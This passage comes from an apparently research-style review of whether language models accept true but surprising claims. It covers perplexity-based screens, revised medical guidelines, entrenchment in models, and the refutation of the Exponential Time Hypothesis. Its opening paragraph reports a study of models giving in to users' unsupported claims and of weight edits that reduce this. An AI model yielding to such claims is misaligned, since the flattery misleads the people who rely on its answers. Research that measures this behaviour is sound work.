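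In two smaller open models, the same weights seem to support both giving in to users' unsupported claims and accepting corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero, out of billions, selecting them using only cases in which the model gave in to an unsupported claim. The models then gave in less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from the other sources. Their scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Training a model to resist unsupported claims may therefore make it reject some useful corrections. A separate screen would not change how the model handles documents, though it would still make false rejections of its own.

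Corrections matter most when a model is confidently wrong. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified such cases by sampling each model's answer to a question 100 times, using 20 wordings. It classed a model as consistently wrong if statistical tests showed that its answers favoured a single wrong option. In other cases, models wavered between options or guessed. The study then supplied documents supporting the right answer and examined which of their features predicted that a model would settle on that answer.

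The document's length and the model's uncertainty about its wording mattered whatever the model had believed before. Otherwise, consistently wrong models responded to a different mix of features from the rest. Summaries that were shorter but still fluent and close to the question helped models in every other state, but not consistently wrong ones. Adding details of the source, such as the title of the Wikipedia article, worked better for those models.

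The experiment can't show whether naming a reliable source can correct a model's firmly held error, because the prompts that added source details also told the models to put the document ahead of their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that such an instruction can be enough by itself. Combining source details with careful summaries raised the rate of successful corrections by only 4.3 percentage points on average. Xiao and colleagues used no false documents, so the same changes might also make falsehoods more persuasive.

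### Entrenchment and over-reaction

Two studies from late 2026 appear to contradict each other about how models handle new evidence. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found that models stick to their conclusions. Their puzzles used invented words so that models couldn't answer from memory. A model might read that deraws normally glow and that Kitylu is a deraw, and conclude that Kitylu glows. It might then read in a later message that Kitylu is an exception. After each message, the model had to say whether the conclusion still held.

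The researchers compared models' accuracy after messages that supported their current "yes" answer and after messages that overturned it. Models were significantly more accurate after supporting messages in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type, though one of the 17 gaps was under one percentage point. On puzzles about general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right after 97% of the supporting messages and 3.5% of the overturning ones. GPT-5-mini correctly identified 95% of the overturning messages as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time.

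Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Inertia would look much the same, since a model that always repeated its last answer would do well on messages that support it and badly on messages that overturn it. Either way, the model formed the belief only a few messages earlier, which is very different from absorbing a fact from thousands of documents in pretraining.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite fault. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best protein variant, catalyst or set of reaction conditions in seven published datasets. Each model chose a batch of experiments, saw the results and chose again, usually for ten rounds. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to belong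 to the best candidate.

Their test relies on the fact that a rational agent's next change of mind can't be predicted from its present beliefs, since someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. If high probabilities regularly fall and low ones regularly rise, the agent is over-reacting to new data. If beliefs keep moving further in the direction they already lean, the agent is entrenched. The researchers corrected for measurement error, which can look like over-reaction because an estimate that is too high by chance will probably be lower next time.

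After the correction, all five models still over-reacted. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. This pattern held whether the prompt used the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels or removed the chemistry entirely. Akke and colleagues attribute it to "context-stickiness", a tendency to base decisions on the data already in the prompt. An intention to explore appeared in 92% of the models' reasoning traces, yet the models kept choosing candidates close to ones they had already tested.

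Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the clash, but the division Akke and colleagues draw from earlier work doesn't fit *DERELAB*. They argue that researchers had seen entrenchment only where models had rich prior knowledge and no new data. In *DERELAB*, models had no prior knowledge of the invented words, and every message gave them new data.

Extended reasoning is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two studies. The biochemical study measured beliefs in models that reasoned before choosing, while most models in the puzzle study answered directly. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, its gap on the puzzles about rules and exceptions shrank from 67 percentage points to 1. But GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had a 67-point gap on the same puzzles, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

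The answer format may also matter. The puzzles required a yes, a no or an "unknown", whereas the biochemical study tracked probabilities, which can change a lot without changing which option is most likely. Both results may also reflect the same tendency. A model that relies heavily on what is already in its prompt will seem to update too little when the prompt contains its own earlier answer, and too much when it contains a few noisy measurements. The two studies have no models in common, so testing this would require giving the same models both tasks, with and without their earlier answers in the prompt.

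If that explanation is right, a screen could avoid the stubbornness by scoring each edit in a fresh conversation, where the model has no earlier verdict to repeat. If the screen let the model read the supporting evidence first, over-reaction would be a problem, since one weak experiment might get a false claim accepted.

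## How surprising true text looks to a model trained before it was written

A model can't have memorised text that appeared after its training cutoff, so new text offers a rough test of how a screen would treat new truths. Researchers can compute how surprising each text is to the model and see which texts a given threshold would refuse. Several groups have only measured the surprise, mostly to forecast experiments or spot important papers, and none was building a screen.

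### Choosing between a real result and an altered one

The best-known test is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). It has 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or by swapping the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods unchanged and kept the text coherent. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

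Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on the test, while the 171 human experts who took it averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% counting only answers from those who rated themselves most expert on the subject. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap, because a small model trained from scratch on other neuroscience papers also beat the experts.

The models still got about one pair in five wrong, rating the altered result as likelier than the published one. In those 37 or so pairs, a screen that accepted the more plausible version would have let in the false result. A few of these may not be mistakes, since the benchmark counts the published result as correct and some published results are wrong.

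Adding a second model would not help much, because models tended to get the same pairs wrong. The correlation between two models' rankings of the pairs by difficulty averaged 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between models and people it was only 0.15, so a human reviewer would probably catch some mistakes that another model would repeat. Models were also right more often when the gap in perplexity was wide, so a screen could send pairs with a small gap to a person.

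The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences without the rest of the abstract. This is discouraging for anyone screening edits, because an edit request is often a single sentence. Models tuned for conversation also did worse than the base models they came from.

### Judging one text at a time

BrainBench is an easier task than screening edits because it compares two versions of the same abstract. The versions share a subject, length and style, so the effects of these on perplexity largely cancel, leaving the effect of the different results. A screen usually has only one claim to compare with a fixed cut-off.

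Suppose a 200-token abstract has a perplexity of 10, and one of its tokens is the word "increases", to which the model gives a probability of 40%. An altered version replaces it with "decreases", which has a probability of 4%, and the other tokens keep their probabilities. The new word is ten times less likely, but perplexity averages over all 200 tokens, so it rises only by a factor of 10^(1/200), from 10 to 10.12. Someone comparing the two versions can still pick the right one by its lower perplexity.

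A cut-off can't rely on a difference that small, because true abstracts differ from one another by far more. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) scored about 1.8 million abstracts with Llama 3 8B. Their perplexity averaged 9.19, and the standard deviation of 5.85 was about fifty times the gap in the example.

A model can find text more surprising overall and still tell true from false just as well. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small models on twenty years of neuroscience papers, and trained others on the same papers with the characters in reverse order. Tested on reversed abstracts, the second group had significantly higher perplexity on the true versions at every model size, yet it picked the true version over the false one about as often as the first group did. A perplexity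 cut-off suited to the first group would therefore have rejected more true abstracts if applied to the second. Part of the difference in perplexity may come from the tokenizers, since the two groups split text into different tokens and perplexity is an average per token.

Newer models also struggle to forecast individual results. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 to predict, in 24 tasks, how a planned change would affect a machine-learning system. The model had to give ranges that would contain the real outcome 80% of the time, but they contained it 51% of the time. A screen that refused any result outside these ranges would have refused nearly half of the true results.

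Explaining why the change should work did not clearly improve the model's forecasts. When the researchers gave the model a card extracted from each explanation, its ranges were 21% wider on average but contained the outcome only 49% of the time. This was a poor test of explanations, though, because only 66 of the 144 cards had any content. Another version of the model received all 144 explanations in full, and its forecasts were not detectably more accurate than without them. In separate experiments on predicting the toxicity of molecules, explanations cut the disagreement between two forecasts of the same result by 64.5% but reduced the average error by less than 1%. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model's answer is correct because the model repeats it.

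### Two million new papers

Zhang and Evans tested whether a model's surprise could serve as a proxy for scientists' surprise. They took more than two million papers published after the training cutoffs of five open models, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and compared each abstract's perplexity with what happened to the paper.

In the natural and social sciences, surprising papers were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious journals. The odds ratios imply that when perplexity doubles, the odds of appearing in the top 5% of journals by citation impact rise by 46% to 60%, depending on the model, and the odds of appearing in the bottom 5% rise by 41% to 65%. At seven AI conferences, the odds of winning an award rose by 64% to 102%. Retracted papers also had higher perplexity than average. These patterns are weak, though statistically clear because the sample included nearly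 two million papers. Perplexity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in which papers reached a top journal.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effects of a screen that refuses the most surprising tenth of papers. For Llama 3 8B, the cut-off would be a perplexity of about 14.3, based on the published percentiles. The estimates below assume that the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve within each group, and that it varies as much among retracted papers as among other papers. The ranges cover four models.

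| Group of papers | Estimated share refused |
|---|---|
| All papers in the natural and social sciences | 10% |
| 33 papers behind items on year-end lists of notable science | 21–29% |
| 33 papers that a panel of scientists named as surprising | 34–46% |
| 20 papers that the same panel named as unsurprising | 6–11% |
| 127 award-winning AI conference papers | 32–38% |
| 10,639 other papers from the same conferences | 22–30% |
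| Retracted papers (354, or 186 for one of the models) | 17–25% |

The screen would refuse celebrated papers at about the same rate as retracted ones, so a refusal would barely help a developer guess which kind a paper was. With Llama 3 8B, it would refuse about 178,000 papers in total, including around 90 of the 354 retracted ones, or roughly 2,000 papers for every retracted one.

That ratio makes the screen look worse than it is, because journals can take years to retract a paper and never retract most of the false ones. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism and other misconduct, so a retracted paper isn't necessarily wrong. The estimate for the year-end lists is based on 33 papers, so the real share could be anywhere from about one in ten to four in ten. Even so, the numbers rule out a screen that reliably refuses bad papers and spares important ones.

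The screen would refuse 22% to 30% of ordinary AI conference papers, two or three times the rate for science as a whole. This is probably because the field keeps coining names and terms, not because its papers are false that much more often. A developer could set a separate cut-off for each field, but a high score also means different things in different fields. In the arts and humanities, surprising papers were much less likely to appear in top journals and more likely to appear in the lowest-ranked ones.

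Zhang and Evans argue that perplexity measures meaning and not just wording. They replaced up to ten words with synonyms in each of 1,000 abstracts, and perplexity settled less than half a standard deviation from its starting value. A shift of that size matters little in a study that averages over thousands of papers, but it is large for a cut-off applied to each abstract. With Llama 3 8B, half a standard deviation is 2.9 points, and a shift close to that would move an abstract from the top 18% for perplexity into the refused top 10% without changing what it claims.

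In one of Zhang and Evans's examples, an abstract about how liquids turn into glass describes its method as "distortions-sensitive", and those three tokens had an average perplexity of about 555,000. In a 200-token abstract whose other tokens have an average perplexity of 9, that wording alone would raise the abstract's perplexity by 18%, some fifteen times as much as reversing the result did in the earlier example. When Zhang and Evans traced perplexity word by word through eight abstracts, it was highest in the methods in five of them and in the findings in three. The scores from a screen of whole abstracts would therefore often reflect how scientists did the work rather than what they found.

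All of these models are small by current standards, and a larger one would have learned more of the background to a new paper. It might still rank the papers similarly. The four main models ranked them in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93, even though the largest has about eight times as many parameters as the smallest.

### Events after 1913

A model with a very early cutoff can be tested on a much longer run of later events. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026; a different Luo) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They measured its surprise at 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 by giving it a short description of each event followed by its year.

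They measured surprise in bits per byte. A byte is one character in most English text, and each extra bit means the model assigns the text half the probability. The measure doesn't depend on how a model splits words into tokens, so it compares models more fairly than perplexity does.

| Model | Training cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
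| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

For TypewriterLM, the difference adds up to about 22 bits over a 60-character description, which makes a typical later event nearly five million times less probable than a typical earlier one. A probability threshold low enough to accept most earlier events would probably still refuse a large share of later ones. The modern model shows a similar increase, but this figure is much less certain because only 38 of the events came after its training cutoff.

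Talkie-1930 has nearly twice as many parameters as TypewriterLM, and events before its cutoff were less surprising to it than earlier events were to TypewriterLM. Events after the cutoff were about equally surprising to each model. This suggests that predicting past events better may not make later events less surprising, but it is only a hint because the two models were tested on different sets of later events.

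Some of the surprise comes from how the events are described. The descriptions are in the English of modern Wikipedia, with many words, countries and organisations that didn't exist in 1913. The score also includes the year, and books written before 1913 rarely mention years such as 1969. The test includes only events that really happened, so it can't show whether the model would have found a false history of the twentieth century, written in the same style, any more surprising than the true one.

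A little text from after the cutoff also got into the training data, which would make later events look slightly less surprising than they should. For example, TypewriterLM could generate the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of government reports whose later volumes had passed their date filter because the series began in 1882. But even by a lenient standard, the model and its tuned versions showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of later events.

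### Improbable or impossible

A screen could let through quite surprising text if it refused only what can't happen. For that to work, the model's probabilities would have to separate impossible events from improbable ones, and Michaelov and colleagues found that they often don't, as an earlier section described. Their detailed results show when the separation fails. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on 154 pairs of sentences, such as different endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...".

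| Possible but unusual ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which the possible one scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| "patient", which fits the topic | "stamp", which doesn't | 97% |
| "guest", which doesn't fit | "stamp", which doesn't fit | 79% |
| "patient", which fits | "medication", which fits | 79% |
| "guest", which doesn't fit | "medication", which fits | 31% |

When the topic gave no misleading cue, the model usually ranked the possible event higher. When the impossible word fitted the topic and the possible one didn't, the model was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Across all the models, accuracy on that last comparison ranged from 17% to 43%. Some of the best scores came from BLOOM, an older model family, and the worst came from Gemma 2, a newer one. Michaelov and colleagues also followed ten sizes of another model family through training. These models generally improved on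 the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

Real discoveries may often look like the last row, because they connect things that people hadn't written about together. Zhang and Evans found that the more surprising an abstract was, the more its paper cited work from other fields. But a falsehood can easily use only the expected vocabulary, especially if someone wrote it to get past a screen.

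The test was narrow, though. Its sentences were short, and every impossible one gave an inanimate thing a role that only a living being could fill. The models might have done better with a paragraph of context, as they did on BrainBench. They might also have done better if asked outright whether a medication can discover a cure, but that screen would not be based on probability.

### When surprise is a good reason for doubt

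The best argument for screening comes from attempts to repeat published experiments. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Results that raters found more surprising were less likely to replicate, with a correlation of about −0.24.

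If surprise ratings followed a bell curve, that correlation would imply that about 45% of the less surprising half replicated and about 27% of the more surprising half. Refusing the more surprising half would then have blocked about 36 findings that failed and about 14 that held up. This would do more good than harm unless losing a true finding is more than two and a half times as harmful as accepting a false one. But the balance depends heavily on how many findings fail. Almost two-thirds of these did, and few developers would face a stream of edits that bad. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

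Bayes' rule explains why surprising findings should turn out false more often. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16. It raises the probability that the effect is real from 50% to 94%, from 10% to 64%, or from 1% to only 14%, depending on how likely the effect was beforehand.

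A fixed cut-off assumes that every edit is backed by equally strong evidence. Journals come closer to this than most sources of edits, because many of them expect results to pass the same test of significance. If passing that test gives a likelihood ratio of 16, a cut-off at a prior of about 6% would refuse exactly the findings that are more likely false than true. A developer who feeds a model single, unreplicated studies could reasonably use that cut-off, but it would be far too strict for a finding that five laboratories have confirmed.

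Perplexity also differs from the kind of surprise that predicted failure in psychology. People rated how unexpected those findings were, and odd vocabulary or an unusual method might not have affected their ratings. The two kinds of surprise seem to overlap, since the papers that a panel of scientists named as surprising in Zhang and Evans's study had higher perplexity. But the panel had only eleven members, and many of the papers they named would still have passed the screen.

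People can also judge a finding better when they know how strong the evidence is. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict which of 27 social-science studies had replicated. Participants were right 59% of the time when they read only a plain description of the study, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. A perplexity screen that scored only the claim would not take the strength of the evidence into account.

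## Tests on revised medical and scientific knowledge

A revised fact is harder for a model to learn than a fact about an unfamiliar subject, because the training text contains the old answer, often thousands of times. For instance, when laboratories stopped adjusting kidney tests for race, years of textbooks still described the adjustment. Medicine is a good field for testing revisions because its institutions publish dated versions of the same advice, so researchers can compare a model's answer with both the old and new versions.

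### Questions whose answers changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) builds two sets of questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question and are often updated. The larger set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. A language model wrote each question from a review's abstract and gave it one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators agreed with 92 of 100 sampled verdicts. The smaller set, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed, out of 1,535 that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The annotators checked all 512.

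Eight models answered from memory. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of cases of each verdict that a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that verdict.

| Model | All questions | Changed questions, old verdicts | Changed questions, latest verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
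| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Six of the eight models did better against the old verdicts than against the latest ones, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that the models rely on outdated knowledge. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because most of the models were close to chance. Choosing among the three verdicts at random would score about 33 on the changed questions with either set of verdicts, and would match the old verdict a third of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match the old verdict 46% of the time without using any stored knowledge. The models' explanations are better evidence.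 Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

Only 115 of the changed verdicts, or 22%, switched between supported and refuted. In 237 cases the old verdict was "not enough information", so the revision filled a gap. In another 160 the latest verdict is "not enough information", so the revision withdrew an earlier conclusion. A screen might easily accept the revisions that filled a gap, since the model had no firm answer that conflicted with them. Withdrawals are harder to screen because they remove a conclusion without providing a replacement to score. In 2014, for example, a Cochrane review found strong support for giving probiotics to very premature babies to prevent a dangerous bowel disease. The 2023 edition called for more trials. Mistral answered that probiotics work and cited the 2014 review.

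The old answers have had more time to spread. Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's open training data for each review's title and found that older titles generally appeared more often. Yet OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the latest verdicts, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Adding the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised the scores of five models by 3 to 16 points, but none scored above 42.2.

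### Models that had the new guideline in front of them

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes to recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines. The model received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and had to produce the current recommendation.

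GPT-5 judged each answer on three criteria. An answer recognized the revision if it reflected the change, and it was clinically correct if a doctor could properly follow it. It fully incorporated the revision only if it included everything that mattered clinically. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for those over 60 with healthy kidneys. An answer that limits the drug to people over 60 recognizes the revision but doesn't fully incorporate it, because it omits the requirement for healthy kidneys.

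| Model | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B (a medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 14 models, but the share of revisions it recognized was still 20.1 percentage points higher than the share it fully incorporated. Within a model family, larger models generally did better on both measures, but the gap did not reliably shrink. Two clinicians who assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers found a wider gap of 40 points. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically wrong.

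Models may fail to fully incorporate a revision partly because they accept it without giving up the old belief. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and mixed old advice with new in 4.5%, but together these account for at most about a quarter of the answers that fell short. Most of the rest left out details or got the strength of the recommendation or the group of patients wrong. Telling the model to put the new evidence first cut the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3% but did not detectably increase how often it fully incorporated the revision.

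Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 72% of revisions that removed a recommendation, more than of any other kind, although these should be hard for a model that tends to keep old advice. It fully incorporated only 41% of revisions that replaced old advice with new. Old content survived most often, in around 10% of answers, when a guideline kept a recommendation but changed its strength or the patients it covered. Even in those answers, the model could have copied the old advice from the prompt instead of recalling it.

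The weights still hold whatever they held before, because the new guideline was only in the prompt. Training on the guideline could change that but might leave the same gaps in detail. A developer who counts the true edits a screen accepts will therefore overestimate how much the model learns from them.

### Training on recommendations the model had rejected

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a model on true claims it had rejected. They showed Qwen3-4B current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body whose cancer guidelines change several times a year, and asked whether each was correct. Whenever the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and built training questions around the difference between the two recommendations. A screen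 that relied on this model's judgment would have refused every recommendation in the training set. The set includes only rejected recommendations, so it can't show how often the model rejects current advice.

The study compared four styles of training question, two retrieval systems and two knowledge-editing methods. The main test, SEER-Bench, has 1,992 cases in which the model must work out the stage of a patient's cancer under current rules. HealthBench Professional tests how well a model handles real tasks from clinicians.

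| Method | Cancer staging | HealthBench Professional | Older lung cancer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 | 32.7% |
| Training: match several cases to a shared list of answers | 64.8% | 0.263 | 23.2% |
| Training: short answers | 62.7% | 0.253 | 26.8% |
| Training: fill in the blank | 61.5% | 0.237 | 28.7% |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 | 25.0% |
| RECIPE (knowledge editing) | 63.8% | 0.099 | 25.6% |
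| AlphaEdit (direct weight editing) | 57.9% | 0.087 | 20.8% |

Training on the rejected recommendations improved staging, so the model's initial rejection was a poor reason to withhold the training. Matching questions worked best, perhaps because they made the model tell similar cases apart. AlphaEdit barely improved staging and cut the general clinical score by almost two-thirds. For a developer using AlphaEdit, this damage would be a better reason to refuse edits than their implausibility.

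Frequent changes to the staging rules did not make the model harder to teach. It started at 54.5% on cases where the rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and at 62.6% on cases with fewer changes. Matching questions raised these scores by 7.9 and 6.3 points, respectively. Part of the gain might come from general practice with cancer cases, since the training material covered more than staging. Huang and colleagues also trained only on current advice, so the study can't show whether false recommendations that were equally implausible to the model would have been harder to teach.

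An old test can penalize a true edit, as the last column of the table shows. Its lung cancer questions come from an earlier benchmark, and experts found that only 43.8% of them still agreed with the current guideline. Every updated version of the model scored lower on these questions than the original did. A developer who used this benchmark to check for damage would have undone the updates.

Without any editing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same questions. The answer marked correct is up to date for at most 43.8% of them, so the model must have chosen a superseded answer on at least 41% of all questions. Some questions may not have offered the current answer as an option, but the score is still a warning that a capable model can know old guidelines very well.

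### Evidence that conflicts with expected biology

A screen could let the model read the evidence before judging a claim. This helps only if the model follows the evidence even when the conclusion is unexpected. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests whether models do this, using a logic puzzle written as a set of laboratory reports.

In each case, twelve laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments. A copying accident may have reversed a laboratory's whole record, so that increases appear as decreases and vice versa. If two laboratories report the same direction for the same experiment, either both records are reversed or neither is, and if they report opposite directions, exactly one is. There are 24 constraints: 22 such comparisons and the known status of two laboratories. No answer satisfies all 24, but one satisfies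 23, another 22, and the rest at most 21.

The researchers then varied the biology. For example, two laboratories might both report that poly(I:C), a molecule that imitates viral RNA, lowered the activity of the gene CXCL10. Biologists would expect the activity to rise, which suggests that both records are reversed. If both laboratories report a rise instead, that clue disappears, but they still agree, so the logical constraint is the same. In one version of each case, expected biology favoured the answer that satisfied only 22 constraints, and in the other it favoured neither.

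The table gives the share of 48 cases in which each model found the answer that satisfied 23 constraints.

| Model | Constraints stated directly | Reports, biology favours the other answer | Reports, biology neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 60% |
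| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 31% |

Claude Opus 5 could solve the logic, but when the correct answer conflicted with biological expectations, it chose the biologically expected answer in 71% of cases. That fell to 2% when the biological preference was removed. The 12-point change for GPT-5.6 Sol was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With only 48 cases, the true effect could range from a 4-point drop to a 29-point rise, so biological expectations may influence this model too. Zeevi and colleagues caution against reading much into the results for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, which often failed even when the constraints were stated directly.

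Following expected biology may not be a mistake. The favoured answer agreed with the expected direction in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports, and a scientist might well accept one more inconsistency in exchange. However, the instructions allowed for one inconsistent comparison, and the favoured answer breaks two constraints. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that satisfying more constraints is always better science.

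The researchers also point out that the reports are synthetic, and that a language model proposed the expected directions and no biologist validated them. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they tested, although the tests ran in fresh sessions. Each model answered each case once, and they saw only its final answers.

The reports did not label which experiments were repeats, so a model had to work that out. Claude Opus 5 found the better-supported answer in 44% of cases when prompted to look for a formal representation of the problem. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment, raised this to 92%. Without that sentence, the model may have settled for the biological answer without looking for pairs of experiments. A developer who asks a model to judge an edit on its evidence could therefore get a much better judgment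 by explaining how the pieces of evidence are related.

### A widely believed hypothesis that was false

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a recent case of experts being confidently wrong. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Given a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, made of clauses of three variables each, the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better, meaning that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

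In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this is false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with fellow computer scientist Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a smaller factor,

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. The fraction shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.31 when n is 2^1024 and 0.06 when n is 2^65536. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs.

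Models trained before that month were trained on 25 years of papers that assumed the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch printed a note from two years earlier that called the hypothesis "widely believed". The note applied the same phrase to two other assumptions about how hard certain problems are, and AI refuted both of those in October as well. A fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, which Gasarch favoured, turned out to be true. A screen based on Gasarch's expectations would have accepted that result and rejected the three refutations.

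Gasarch believed the hypothesis partly from personal opinion and partly because many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which, according to the note, is not mathematical evidence. By Bayes' rule, those failures would be strong evidence only if someone would probably have found a faster method had one existed. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nobody could have come across such a method by trying to solve practical problems faster, so the failures were weak evidence.

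Expectations also affect what people look for. When specialists mostly believe a claim, few search for a counterexample, and the lack of one then looks like support. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that belief in another conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved, had probably limited human progress.

Researchers still need working assumptions. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) argues that a science can be too sceptical, and cites Scott Aaronson's remark that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature. P ≠ NP is the unproved claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. A working assumption does harm when it becomes a core belief that no proof can overturn.

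A model that accepts the refutation also has to revise the conclusions that depended on the hypothesis. Many published results have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard". Their conclusions have lost that support, but as Fortnow points out, the problems may still be hard. The new algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, and P versus NP is still open. A model that learned only that "the hypothesis is false" might keep citing the old results as evidence that the problems are hard, or might wrongly conclude that they are all easy. Either error would be a failure of incorporation like those in ChronoEvo.

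### What a machine-checked proof adds

A screen that rejected the refutation would also reject many bad proofs. Amateurs and professionals have announced solutions to P versus NP for decades, and none has held up. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes assuming that any new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise. This assumption is as sceptical as a credibility limit, but a good enough argument can overturn it.

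Plausibility isn't even a reliable way to catch bad proofs, because many of them reach the expected conclusion. Vinay Deolalikar in 2010 and Norbert Blum in 2017 each announced a proof that P ≠ NP, and other researchers found serious errors in both. A screen given only the conclusion would have accepted both, since nearly everyone in the field believes that P ≠ NP. Experts also disagree about how likely it is that P = NP. Ryan Williams put the chance at 20%, which Fortnow called nearly 20% too high in Computational Complexity (2018). With a cut-off of 5%, a screen based on Williams's estimate would accept the claim that P = NP, while one based on Fortnow's would reject it.

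Machine checking separates valid proofs from invalid ones, regardless of how surprising their conclusions are. In Lean, the language OpenAI and Anthropic both used, someone writes out the theorem and every step of its proof, and a program checks whether each step follows.

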